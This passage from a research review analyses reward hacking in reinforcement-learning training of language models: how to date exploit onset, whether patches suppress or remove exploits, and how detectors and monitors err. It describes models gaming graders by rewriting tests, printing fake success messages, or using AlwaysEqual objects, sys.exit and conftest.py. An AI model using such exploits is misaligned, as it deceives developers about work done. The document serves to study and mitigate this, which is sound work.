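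Researchers also label the same behaviour differently. In an example from Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini was asked at step 5 to check whether two strings are one edit apart. The model added its own tests, and in one it wrongly stated that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart. Its solution failed that test, so it earned only the 0.5 points for code that compiles. Wu and Tang call this a failed hack, and it would be an attempt under the definitions in *Steering RL Training*. Deng and colleagues would count it as a full exploit, because their label includes failed attempts if the model's tests would reject a correct solution.

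Zheng and colleagues found that public benchmarks also differ on whether failed attempts count as reward hacking. They therefore recorded the position of both the first attempt and the first successful action in each exploit. Training teams could do the same, so that others can apply a different definition later.

#### Thresholds on the share of rollouts

Deng and colleagues' t50 has a fixed threshold of half of all rollouts. *Steering RL Training* compares exploits with correct answers instead, so its threshold depends on how good the model is at the task. Llama-3.2-3B solved 6.8% of Wu and Tang's test puzzles after training without a loophole. If it solved the same share during training, 18 exploits among 256 rollouts would outnumber the correct answers, whereas t50 would require 128. A weak model would therefore appear to exploit sooner than a strong one even if exploits spread equally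 fast in both.

A threshold that the share has to reach only once is also sensitive to chance. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the true share of exploits stays at 45% for 20 steps, with 256 independent rollouts per step. The measured share has about a 6% chance of reaching the threshold in any one step, and about a 70% chance of reaching it at least once in the 20 steps. If it has to stay at or above the threshold for three steps in a row, the chance falls below 1%.

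*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a sustained onset of this kind. Developers have to wait for the extra checks before they can confirm one. If they check every ten steps and require three positive checks in a row, they confirm an onset 20 steps after the first of those checks. They also miss any exploitation that ends before the third check, and a run that stops between the first and third checks counts as having no onset.

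### Reporting an interval

Researchers can avoid relying on one threshold by trying several and reporting the range of dates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an environment called CHERRL, in which they planted the flaw themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on either general instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) or health questions (HealthBench), with a larger language model as the judge. A second judge gave a bonus to any answer with a chosen feature:

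reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. The feature was certain words (lexical bias), friendly closing phrases (tone), praise of the answer itself (self-praise) or a particular layout (format). Because the researchers recorded the clean score separately, they could see how much of the reward came from the planted bias. For example, an average gap of 0.10 between the reward and the clean score means that 20% of the answers received the bonus.

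They combined this gap with a second measure, the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. They smoothed both over five steps and defined the onset as the first step at which both passed their thresholds. Pairing three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) gave 12 estimates of the onset per run. They reported the most common estimate as the onset and the earliest and latest as an interval.

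| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In four of the six runs, the interval is at most 14 steps wide, so the choice of threshold makes little difference. It matters much more for the format bias, where the dates are up to 142 steps apart. In five of the six runs, the reported onset is the earliest of the 12 dates, so the end of the interval is more useful to developers who prefer strict thresholds.

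The intervals measure only how much the estimated start of the exploit depends on the thresholds. Each interval comes from a single run, and in a run with another seed the exploit could easily start outside it. The interval of 91 to 95 for HealthBench with the lexical bias is therefore not evidence that the exploit would usually start within those five steps.

In the other two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, no hacking appeared before training ended. These runs are censored, so the six onsets alone understate the typical time to onset. The interval between the earliest and latest dates can also be censored. When Wang and colleagues repeated the VerInstruct format run with a bonus of 0.3, the earliest of the 12 dates was step 316, but the latest was at an unknown step after 360.

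### Finding an exploit and amplifying it

Wang and colleagues distinguish how soon a model finds a bias, which they measure by the onset, from how fast it then amplifies the bias. The onset comes some time after the model first finds the bias, because by then at least 16% of answers already receive the bonus. But the distinction helps explain why some intervals are much wider than others.

The share of answers with the feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with the lexical bias on HealthBench, but took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% with the format bias on VerInstruct. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% would therefore delay the measured onset by about five steps in the lexical run and about 140 in the format run. The format share first reached 20% at step 171, so a rule based on that share alone could have dated the onset 130 steps earlier than the combined rule did.

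The researchers attribute the format's slow growth to the difficulty of producing it. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical feature, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 also left the format's growth almost unchanged, at 140 and 143 steps. Both results support their explanation, but only one of the four features was hard to produce, so something else about the format could be responsible.

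An exploit that spreads slowly gives a team that has just patched an environment more time to intervene between the first warning and the point where exploits dominate. Reporting the steps at which the share of exploits passes 20%, 40% and 60% would show how much time the team has, which a single onset date doesn't.

#### Does the odds ratio predict onset?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model finds a bias sooner if the feature tends to occur in answers that are good anyway. They measure this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

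odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among the others

An answer is successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 30% of successful answers and 20% of the others contain the feature, the odds are 0.3/0.7 and 0.2/0.8, and their ratio is about 1.7. Ordinary training on good answers would then also make the feature more common. When the ratio is below 1, the feature is more common in poor answers, and training for quality tends to make it rarer.

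Across the six runs, onset tends to come later when the ratio is lower, with a rank correlation of −0.83. But with so few runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the two self-praise runs, which have by far the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Without them, the correlation is −0.4. The two runs also share a bias, so they are not fully independent evidence.

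The researchers repeated two of the settings with different bonuses and concluded that the relationship held. Their own figures don't support this:

| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: ratio, onset | Lexical on HealthBench: ratio, onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88, step 316 | 0.79, step 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86, step 301 | 0.91, step 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, step 262 | 0.87, step 70 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the lexical bias had the lower ratio but took hold much earlier, the opposite of the prediction. Ratios calculated from the first 30 steps instead of 60 gave the wrong order for all three bonuses.

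The odds ratio also leaves out how often the feature occurs. A phrase that appears in one answer in 10,000 can have the same ratio as one that appears in every third answer. Yet the researchers cite rarity to explain why no hacking appeared in the two settings. Exposure, the measure Lyu and colleagues used, accounts for frequency and is probably the better starting point for a forecast. The odds ratio might add to it, but testing that would take many more than six runs.

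### One run with several dates

In Wu and Tang's puzzle experiments, the possible start dates of an exploit could be far apart within a single run. The models often tried to rewrite the tests in roughly the first ten steps, mostly failed, and then tried to solve the puzzles honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded.

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
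| First attempt | First step |
| Share of attempts passes a low threshold once | Steps 0 to 10 |
| First rewarded exploit | Uncertain, but no later than shortly after step 25 |
| Sustained high share of rewarded exploits | After step 25 |

The first rewarded exploit is hard to date because Wu and Tang report only that most early attempts failed. A few could have earned full reward in the first ten steps without the exploit spreading.

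Developers who count attempts would see the last phase as a return, because the models had tried to rewrite the same function, stopped and started again, while developers who count only rewarded exploits would see it as a first success. The method had also changed. At step 100, Phi-4-mini wrote a test function that only printed "All tests pass" instead of writing real tests, and it earned the full 3.5 points.

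Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what kind of output could pass. The published examples fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a few rollouts happened to print a success message instead of checking anything, and training amplified them.

Under either reading, this is not a recurrence in the sense used for patches, because nobody repaired the environment between the phases. But the same sequence could follow a patch. If developers inspected the model during a lull like the one between steps 10 and 25, they could conclude that the patch had worked shortly before exploitation became dominant. They would have some warning if they kept recording failed attempts after the patch.

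### When an exploit counts as new

After dating an exploit, developers have to decide whether it is new. A workable rule is that it is new if the earlier patch, correctly applied, would not have stopped it. They can usually test this by replaying the exploit against a working version of the patch.

The words "correctly applied" mean that an exploit doesn't count as new if it works only because a patch was faulty. Suppose a model copies the answer from the history of a Java project because, as in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the clean-up software worked only for Python. A working version of the same patch would have stopped the model, so the old exploit has persisted, and developers should repair the patch without recording a new exploit. Otherwise, every programming error in a patch would shorten the measured time to a new exploit.

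Under the same rule, the GitHub downloads in the OpenSWE tasks are a new exploit, because even a perfect removal of the local history would not have prevented them. Zheng and colleagues similarly count repeated tries through one channel as a single exploit and independent routes as separate ones.

#### Reworded variants

A variant that differs only in wording is harder to classify. In the C compiler environment, the patch that changed variable names worked as written, but it did not stop the agent from using a table of stored outputs that ignored names. Under a literal reading of the rule, that table is a new exploit. But the agent was still looking up stored outputs, which the patch was meant to prevent.

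Developers should judge a patch by its aim rather than its code. If the aim was to make stored outputs useless, the patch failed, and the table that ignores names is a variant of the old exploit. The variant still requires another patch, so developers should record it, but separately from new exploits.

The LeetCode loophole is a clearer example. *Steering RL Training* always called the test function run_tests() during training, then used ten similar names when testing the finished models. The models still exploited the loophole in about 79% of answers. A team that tried to patch the loophole by renaming the function could, on a literal reading, record a new exploit after each renaming. If the aim is to stop the model's code from replacing the function that grades it, these are all the same exploit. The same is true of the models' different methods, which included skipping the tests, printing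 values instead of checking them, and writing wrong tests to fit their own solutions.

#### How broad the aim should be

A patch's aim can also be too broad. If the aim is "no reward without doing the task", no exploit would ever be new. *Maco-RL* describes models that took finished code from three places: the git history, a folder of build files and a second copy of the source code. If a patch is meant to remove later history from the repository, the other two routes are new exploits. If it is meant to remove every copy of the finished code, all three routes are the same exploit, and a patch that closes only one is incomplete. The team removed all three sources, along with installed copies of the projects.

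Developers should probably describe a patch's aim by naming the channel it closes, such as the git history or the network. An exploit that takes a different route then counts as new, but a reworded version of the old one does not. They should write the aim down before training resumes, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever description makes the environment look safer.

This rule can also count an exploit as new when the model used it before the patch. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* blocked two of three exploit families partway through training, and exploitation concentrated on the third. The rule counts the third as new because blocking the other two could not have stopped it. If saved rollouts show that the model was already using such an exploit before the patch, the time since the patch measures how fast the exploit spread, not how long the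 model took to find it.

### Detection errors and delay

All of these dates depend on developers recognising exploits. If they miss one, the measured time to a new exploit is too long, or the run looks clean and counts as censored. If they mistake an honest rollout for an exploit, the measured time is too short.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from public datasets. The detectors wrongly flagged between 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3% (GPT-5 Nano) of honest transcripts. Even the lower rate would make the first flagged rollout useless for marking when an exploit began. In a step with 256 honest rollouts, a detector with that rate would raise about six false alarms on average, with a 99.7% chance of at least one.

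A threshold on the share of flagged rollouts is more robust, but detection errors still move it. If p is the true share of exploits, s the fraction of exploits that the detector catches and f the fraction of honest rollouts that it wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The table shows the true share at which half of all rollouts are flagged, for four hypothetical detectors.

| Exploits caught | Honest rollouts flagged | True share when half are flagged |
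|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 55% |
| 60% | 2% | 83% |
| 45% | 2% | Never reached |
| 90% | 35% | 27% |

The third detector's poor performance is realistic. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 transcripts covering 54 categories of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. If the lower rate held during training, a run could consist entirely of exploits and still never reach t50.

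Developers who know s and f can correct the share by solving the formula for p. They can estimate f from honest rollouts, but s may be different for an exploit they have never seen. An error in the share matters less when an exploit spreads quickly. In the lexical run on HealthBench, the true share would rise from 50% to 55% in only two or three steps.

#### Detectors trained on old exploits

A detector built from known examples is most likely to miss new exploits. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on known examples and measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random exploit a higher score than a random honest transcript. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.997 on new examples from the datasets it had trained on. When they left one dataset out of training and tested the model on it, the score averaged 0.895.

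Training on old examples still helped with unfamiliar exploits on five of the six datasets left out, but on the sixth the score fell from 0.869 without training to 0.729 with it. Developers who test a detector only on known exploits will therefore tend to overestimate how well it finds new ones, and their measured times to a new exploit will be too long. They will also recognise persisting exploits more easily than new ones, and so overestimate how much of the problem is persistence.

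Detection is also harder in the kind of work that coding agents do. Quan and colleagues' four strongest detectors with complete results caught a smaller share of exploits on two datasets where models used tools over several turns than on the other datasets, by 25 to 28 percentage points. These two datasets also differ from the others in length and in the types of exploit, so tool use may not be the only cause.

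Tests that the model cannot see are an alternative to using a language model to detect exploits. An answer that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspicious. However, *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both sets, because the hidden tests were no more varied than the visible ones.

#### Dating an exploit from the records

Even a detector that recognises an exploit may misjudge when it began. Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the training records of their six runs, without the clean scores. A simple monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs. If 20% of answers at a step contain an exploit, a sample of three will contain none of them about half the time. In the VerInstruct self-praise run, the same monitor put the start at step 332, 146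 steps too early. One detector can therefore make some environments look safer than they are and others more dangerous.

Their own agent did better by comparing distant steps first, then narrowing the search. Its dates were off by 20 steps on average, and four of the six fell inside the reported intervals. In an exploratory trial with a different underlying model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps of the VerInstruct lexical run. It correctly reported an exploit but dated it to step 631, more than 500 steps late.

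A similar delay arises whenever developers check only occasionally. If they find nothing at step 100 and an exploit at step 150, they know only that it began between those steps. Statisticians call such a time interval-censored, and recording it as step 150 makes the environment look safer than it is. Developers can narrow the interval by searching saved rollouts for the exploit once they know what to look for. Zheng and colleagues' system can relabel an archived run whenever its checks improve, without running the agent again. A team with similar records could correct its earlier onset times each time it learned to recognise another exploit.

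## Whether a patch removes the exploit or only suppresses it

After a patch, a model may train for hundreds of steps without exploiting anything. It may have lost the ability to exploit the flaw, or it may still be able to but not do so because the exploit no longer earns reward. The training record would look the same in both cases unless the model encountered the flaw again, for instance because a later change to the environment undid the patch or because another training environment had the same flaw.

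### Seven branches from one checkpoint

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Mohammad Beigi, Ming Jin and Lifu Huang tested this by changing the reward partway through training. They trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite. The model could exploit three known flaws in the suite by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer (AlwaysEqual), ending the program early with sys.exit, or adding a conftest.py file, which the testing software loads automatically. A rollout counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests but below 0.1 on a complete test suite that was not used in the reward.

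The researchers dated onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of rollouts were exploits. This was at about step 164. At about step 180, when 40% of rollouts were exploits, they copied the checkpoint and continued training in seven branches. Three branches each left one of the three flaws open and patched the other two. The fourth patched all three. The fifth gave a random reward between 0 and 1, and the sixth used the complete tests. The seventh used the complete tests for 80 steps and then returned to the flawed ones. The model was not told that the reward had changed.

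When only one flaw stayed open, the model switched to exploiting it. After 60 steps, it exploited the open flaw in 61% of rollouts when that flaw was AlwaysEqual, 54% when it was conftest.py and 49% when it was sys.exit. In the original run, the share of rollouts with any exploit levelled off at about 65%, so patching two of the three flaws did little to reduce exploitation.

With the complete tests, exploits fell from 40% of rollouts to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. Honest solutions recovered to nearly half of all rollouts. When the flawed tests came back after 80 steps, exploits reached sustained onset again in only 22 steps, although a developer would probably have called the repair successful before then.

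The first three branches are evidence that the model shifted among known exploits. The researchers chose the three families in advance, and the model had already learned to exploit before they patched anything, so the experiment does not estimate how long a model takes to find an unknown flaw.

In each of these branches, the open flaw accounted for 85% to 91% of exploits. The rest may still have used the patched flaws, or a route that was not on the list. Developers with similar records should read the rollouts containing these remaining exploits first, because a new exploit would be among them.

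Beigi, Jin and Huang mention averages over runs but don't give the number of seeds or a range for the 22 steps. The fall from 40% to 3% is too large to be sampling noise within a run, but the exact speed of the return could easily differ with another seed.

### The direct-probe score

To test whether the model could still recognize exploits, the researchers gave every checkpoint the same set of programming problems, each paired with a finished exploit. For each pair, they asked whether the solution solves the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass the tests while failing the task. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The direct-probe score is the share of exploits for which all three answers received at least 4. Human labels agreed with the graders in 92% of 600 audited cases.

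The score was about 0.74 when the branches began. With the complete tests, it stayed near 0.73 while exploits fell to 3% of rollouts. The researchers conclude that the correct reward suppressed the exploits without removing the capability. The exploits' rapid return is consistent with that conclusion.

However, the score measures whether a model can explain an exploit it is shown. This is probably easier than inventing one, and an honest code reviewer needs the same skill. Training on the complete tests put no pressure on the model to lose that skill, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is inclined to exploit. In the same paper, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B ended with a score of 0.82 and exploited the tests in 48% of rollouts, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 0.78 but exploited them in 65%.

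#### What the random reward adds

With the random reward, the share of rollouts that looked like exploits fell to between 4% and 7%, about as low as with the complete tests. But the direct-probe score also fell over 70 steps, from 0.74 towards its early level of about 0.15. Two models that behave similarly can therefore have very different scores. The fall also shows that the score does not always stay high once a model has learned to exploit.

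The researchers interpret the fall as a capability decaying when the reward is incoherent, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Random updates may have damaged the model's general ability to analyse code, which would lower the score. The fall could also come from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which training programs often include, as Wu and Tang's did. If this program had one, the penalty would have been the only consistent influence under a random reward, and it would have pulled both the behaviour and the score back towards their starting values.

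The researchers did not bring back the flawed tests in the random-reward branch, which would be the obvious next experiment. If exploits took much longer than 22 steps to return, the low score would be a useful sign that the capability had faded. If they also returned in about 22 steps, the score would be a poor guide to how easily an exploit comes back.

### What each metric would report

The metrics from the earlier sections describe this experiment very differently. The table measures time from the most recent change of reward and uses the paper's onset rule.

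| Metric | First training | Two flaws patched (three branches) | Complete tests | Flawed tests restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to onset | 164 steps | Within about 60 steps | None in 80 steps | 22 steps |
| Onsets per 1,000 run-steps | 6 | At least 17 | 0 | 45 |
| Families that newly took over | Up to 3 | 1 per branch, 3 in all | 0 | 0 |

With the complete tests, the results look perfect on all three metrics because none of the three exploits earns reward. But the same model took only 22 steps to start exploiting again, so the clean record is poor evidence that the model lost its tendency to exploit, even though it is good evidence that the reward was repaired.

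The count of families can miss exploits that return. It is zero in the last column, where exploits took hold fastest, because the flaws there were old ones. The hazard includes these returns only if developers treat an old exploit as a repeated event rather than as something the run has already had. The rates in the first and last columns are also very rough because each is based on one onset.

### The re-exposure ratio

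A simple way to summarise the faster return is to compare the two waiting times:

re-exposure ratio = steps to onset at first exposure / steps to onset after the flaw reopens

Dividing the time the exploit first took to emerge by the time it took to return gives 164/22, or about 7.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that both took equally long, and a higher ratio means a faster return.

The re-exposure ratio measures how much of the exploit remains in the model after training. The time to a new exploit depends more on which other flaws the environment contains. If an environment has only one flaw and developers patch it perfectly, no new exploit will appear there, but the ratio could still be 7.5. This matters to a team with many environments, because a patch in one doesn't protect the others.

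Given the spread of onset times in Deng and colleagues' runs, a ratio of first-onset time to return time, reported without the number of seeds, is weak evidence of how much faster the exploit returns. It is stronger evidence that the exploit does return faster. Even if the typical first onset came in half the time, at step 82, and the typical return took 50% longer, 33 steps, the ratio would still be about 2.5.

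#### Why the two times are not comparable

The more serious problem is that the two counts begin with different models. The paper's first count begins with a model that had done none of this training. When the flawed tests were restored and the second count began, the model had already trained for about 260 steps and still exploited in 3% of rollouts.

The exploit rate rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps, so the log-odds of an exploit grew by about 0.11 per step. If the untrained model had exploited in 0.1% of rollouts and its log-odds had grown at the same speed, onset would have come at about step 54. By this rough calculation, the lower starting rate would explain 32 of the 142 extra steps, and something else would have to explain the other 110.

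Some of that could be a lasting effect of the earlier exploits, such as knowing versions that work on many problems, and some could come from ordinary programming practice. In the first training run, the share of solutions that passed the complete tests rose until about step 100 and then collapsed, so the model spent much of the 164 steps getting better at honest programming. The ratio of 7.5 combines all of these effects.

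#### Using the whole curve

The ratio also depends on where developers set the threshold for onset. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its data, offers an alternative. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, start from the observation that a model with relevant earlier training learns faster, even if its initial accuracy is no better than that of an untrained one. They retrain the model on the forgotten data and add up how far its error is from the best achievable error at each step:

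delay = Σ (error at step t − best achievable error), for t = 0 to K

For exploits, developers could replace this difference with the gap between the current share of exploits and the level where the share settles. With a settling level of 65%, a step with 3% exploits adds 0.62 to the total and a step with 60% adds 0.05. A small total means the exploit returned quickly. Two models that both reach 25% at step 22 would have the same re-exposure ratio, but their totals would differ if one then reached 65% within ten steps and the other took a hundred.

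Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit for this delay under ordinary gradient descent. The limit is the initial gap in error multiplied by a measure of how hard the remaining optimisation is, which resembles the split above between an exploit's starting rate and how fast it grows. But the proof requires a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys in which training can get stuck, and language model training does not meet that condition. The total is therefore still useful for describing the curve, but the upper limit is not guaranteed to hold.

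### Comparison arms that separate the explanations

The reward-switch experiment lacks a control model that had the same amount of training but never exploited. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, shows why such a control matters in an experiment on image classifiers. They used several unlearning methods to make models forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. Further training on only the remaining pictures then raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%.

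The recovery must have come from something the unlearning had left behind, because a model trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. If the remaining pictures contained enough information to classify the forgotten ones, that model would also have risen above 50%. Typical pictures showed no such contrast, so the result depends on what the model has to forget. It also comes from small image models and is only indirect evidence about exploits in language models.

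For exploits, four comparison arms would separate the explanations.

| Arm | Starting point | Environment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed with the patch | Checkpoint that exploits the flaw | Patched | Time to a new exploit in normal practice |
| Restarted with the patch | Model before training | Patched | Time to a new exploit without a history of exploiting |
| Resumed without the patch | Patched model after a quiet period | Flaw open again | Time for the old exploit to return |
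| Never exploited | Model with equal training on a correct reward | Flaw open for the first time | Time to exploit with practice but no history of exploiting |

If new exploits appear equally soon in both patched arms, the environment is probably responsible. If they appear much sooner in the resumed model, its history of exploiting probably contributes, although its extra practice may too. If neither arm produces an exploit, the patched environment may have few flaws the model can find, and the absence of exploits is weak evidence of what the model would do in other environments.

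The last two arms correct the re-exposure ratio. Suppose Beigi, Jin and Huang had trained the same model on the complete tests for 260 steps from the start and then switched to the flawed ones. If the model had then taken 164 steps to start exploiting, the full ratio of 7.5 would reflect the effect of earlier exploiting. If it had taken 66 steps, that effect would shrink to a factor of 3. If it had taken 22 steps, earlier exploiting would have made no difference, and any model with this much training would exploit quickly.

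Developers also need to resume training from the exploiting checkpoint without any patch, at least for a few steps, to check whether exploitation would have fallen anyway. In the reward-switch experiment, the original run provided this comparison, and its exploit rate kept rising towards 65%.

#### Partial versions of these arms

Lyu and colleagues restarted training with the leading exploit blocked, and another exploit took hold nearly as soon as the first had. They did not also resume training from a model that had already exploited, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a model would have switched to a new exploit faster.

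Khalifa and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a model's history by training six models both with and without contaminated examples. Even after seeing the examples, all six had exploit rates near zero when reinforcement learning began, so the difference could not be seen in their initial behaviour and appeared only under reward. But the examples also gave the models practice at the puzzles, and none of the models had previously earned reward for an exploit.

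Wu and Tang trained two models for 200 steps in an environment where they could not rewrite the tests, then gave them that access when testing the finished models. Phi-4-mini exploited the access in 2.5% of answers and Llama-3.2-3B in 1.9%. These rates are close to the 3% in the reward-switch experiment, although that model had exploited heavily before. The two experiments used different models and definitions, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it illustrates why a low rate after a patch can't show whether the exploit was removed or only suppressed. A direct test would be to resume training with the flaw open, both from models that had exploited it before and from models that had been trained without access to it.

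#### Problems with the clean arms

A restarted model still has what it learned in pretraining. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) tested models that had supposedly forgotten a class of data by finding features specific to that class and strengthening them. The class often came back, both in these models and in models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, which had inherited the features from pretraining. Similarly, restarting with a patch removes a language model's history of earning reward for exploits, but the model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining about test suites and how to fool them.

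A model without that history may also be able to find exploits. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, gave models 99 command-line tasks with known flaws and asked them to find solutions that subverted the task. Qwen3-32B exploited about 30% of the tasks without any additional training, and still exploited about 30% after training on examples from which the researchers had removed every exploit.

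Ward and colleagues' own method reduced this to zero. During training, it sent the updates from known exploits to a separate set of weights, which was then deleted. The model may still have kept the ability to exploit, since it never attempted an exploit and always tried an honest solution. The researchers present the result as evidence of a reduced propensity. They trained only one seed per method. They also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how the model would respond if reinforcement learning began to reward exploits again.

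Developers can run the same prompted test on a patched checkpoint. If the model exploits the flaw when asked, it still has the ability. If it doesn't, it may have lost the ability or the inclination, or the prompt may be poor. Only training the model while the flaw is still exploitable would show how soon the exploit returns.

#### What the arms would cost

The arms with an open flaw can need few runs. If the previously exploiting model's hazard were 7.5 times that of the never-exploited model, developers would need about eight onsets in total, or four runs per arm, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need 66 onsets to have the same chance of detecting a doubled hazard.

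These runs teach the model to exploit, so developers should do them on copies of the model in a sealed environment and discard the weights afterwards. The never-exploited arm takes the most compute because it needs a full training run on a correct reward. Where no correct reward exists, the closest substitute is a checkpoint from before the first exploit, though it has had less training.

### Internal signs that precede an exploit

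Developers might be able to detect a coming exploit from signs inside the model, without reopening a flaw. In the first training run of the reward-switch experiment, the answers to the three probe questions improved in sequence. The score for judging whether a solution was correct passed its threshold at about step 27, the score for predicting what the tests would accept at step 47, and the score for explaining the exploit at step 103. The combined direct-probe score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained exploitation began at step 164.

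The score also provided information that the current exploit rate did not. The researchers compared 200 checkpoints from before onset. Among those with fewer than 5% exploits, high-scoring checkpoints averaged an exploit rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for low-scoring ones. Reading the model's written reasoning would have given a weaker warning, because about a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked directly did not appear there.

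With the complete tests in place after the patch, the model had a high score and few exploits, the same combination that had preceded a rapid rise in exploits in the first run. This time exploits stayed rare because they no longer earned reward. A high score in a patched environment is therefore a reason to check for other open flaws, but it doesn't predict whether or when another exploit will appear.

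In the branches with one open flaw, the score for explaining that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before the model shifted to it. This could help developers who patch several flaws at different times, but they would have only a few steps to act.

The researchers also measured signals in the model's internal activity before it answered the probe questions. These crossed their thresholds another four to seven steps earlier. Removing all three signals lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. The signals are therefore probably involved in exploitation, though removing them also made the model fail more often on problems where it would otherwise have passed the flawed tests with a partly correct solution.

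A developer at step 96 could not have used the internal signals as a live warning, because the researchers built them from a checkpoint at step 200, after exploits had taken hold, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. The direct-probe score has a similar limitation, since it needs a collection of known exploits. But the internal signals did carry over to exploit families not used to build them, with AUROC values between 0.81 and 0.86, so signals from old exploits might help detect new ones.

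Wu and Tang derived a "shortcut" signal without using known exploits. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about programming, in which one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the work properly. They based the signal on the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence. It separated exploits from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, while signals for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance. However, it rose together with the exploit rate, and they do not report that it rose earlier. It may therefore be more useful for recognising an unfamiliar exploit once it appears than for predicting one while exploits are rare.

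## What repeated rounds of patching show

If an environment has a fixed set of flaws and each patch closes one for good, each new exploit should take longer to appear than the last, and eventually they should stop. The waiting time and the number of distinct exploits would then support the same conclusion. Results from 2026 seem to conflict on whether this happens. In simulated rule systems, a model in training kept finding loopholes through 100 steps of patching. On a set of programming tasks, patching cut the success rate of known exploits to zero by the eighth round.

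### A patch after every loophole

The rule systems come from SocioHack, the collection of 72 simulated environments in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. The researchers built 32 of them from real regulations, leaving out the amendments that later closed loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, then rewrote those as invented worlds to make the last 20. A model reads the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan to score as highly as possible, without being told to look for loopholes.

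The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on each system for ten steps of six rollouts. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The reward depends on this score and on the patches so far:

reward = eligibility + rank

A plan that obeys every patch has an eligibility of 1 if it beats the best earlier score and 0.5 if it does not. Rank compares the plan's score with those of the other permitted plans in the same step, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. After each step, Gemini writes a rule against every loophole that succeeded, and the model in training is given the longer list at the next step. Its weights carry over, so each step is a small version of patching an environment and resuming training.

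The researchers measured the results in four ways:

- Recall is the share of real amendments that would close a loophole used in at least one plan.
- Novelty is the share of plans that match no known amendment, after the removal of near-duplicates.
- Depth is a language model's estimate of how many separate patches it would take to close a loophole.
- Survival is the share of loopholes that still work over five rounds, each of which patches the most common loophole left in a shared pool.

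Recall and novelty rely on the judge that agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs. Random guessing would have agreed on about 50, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Recall is probably less reliable than this agreement suggests, because it needs only one match and every extra plan gives the judge another chance to report a false match.

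The table compares the recall of training with that of three methods that used the same number of rollouts without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| All plans written at once, no patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

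On real regulations, training did best and repeated prompting did worst, although both showed the model a growing list of patches. Patches alone therefore did little to push the model towards other loopholes, and training's advantage probably came from the weight updates. Training had no such lead in the other two sets. The researchers attribute this to each of those systems being built around a planted loophole, which leaves little else for the model to find.

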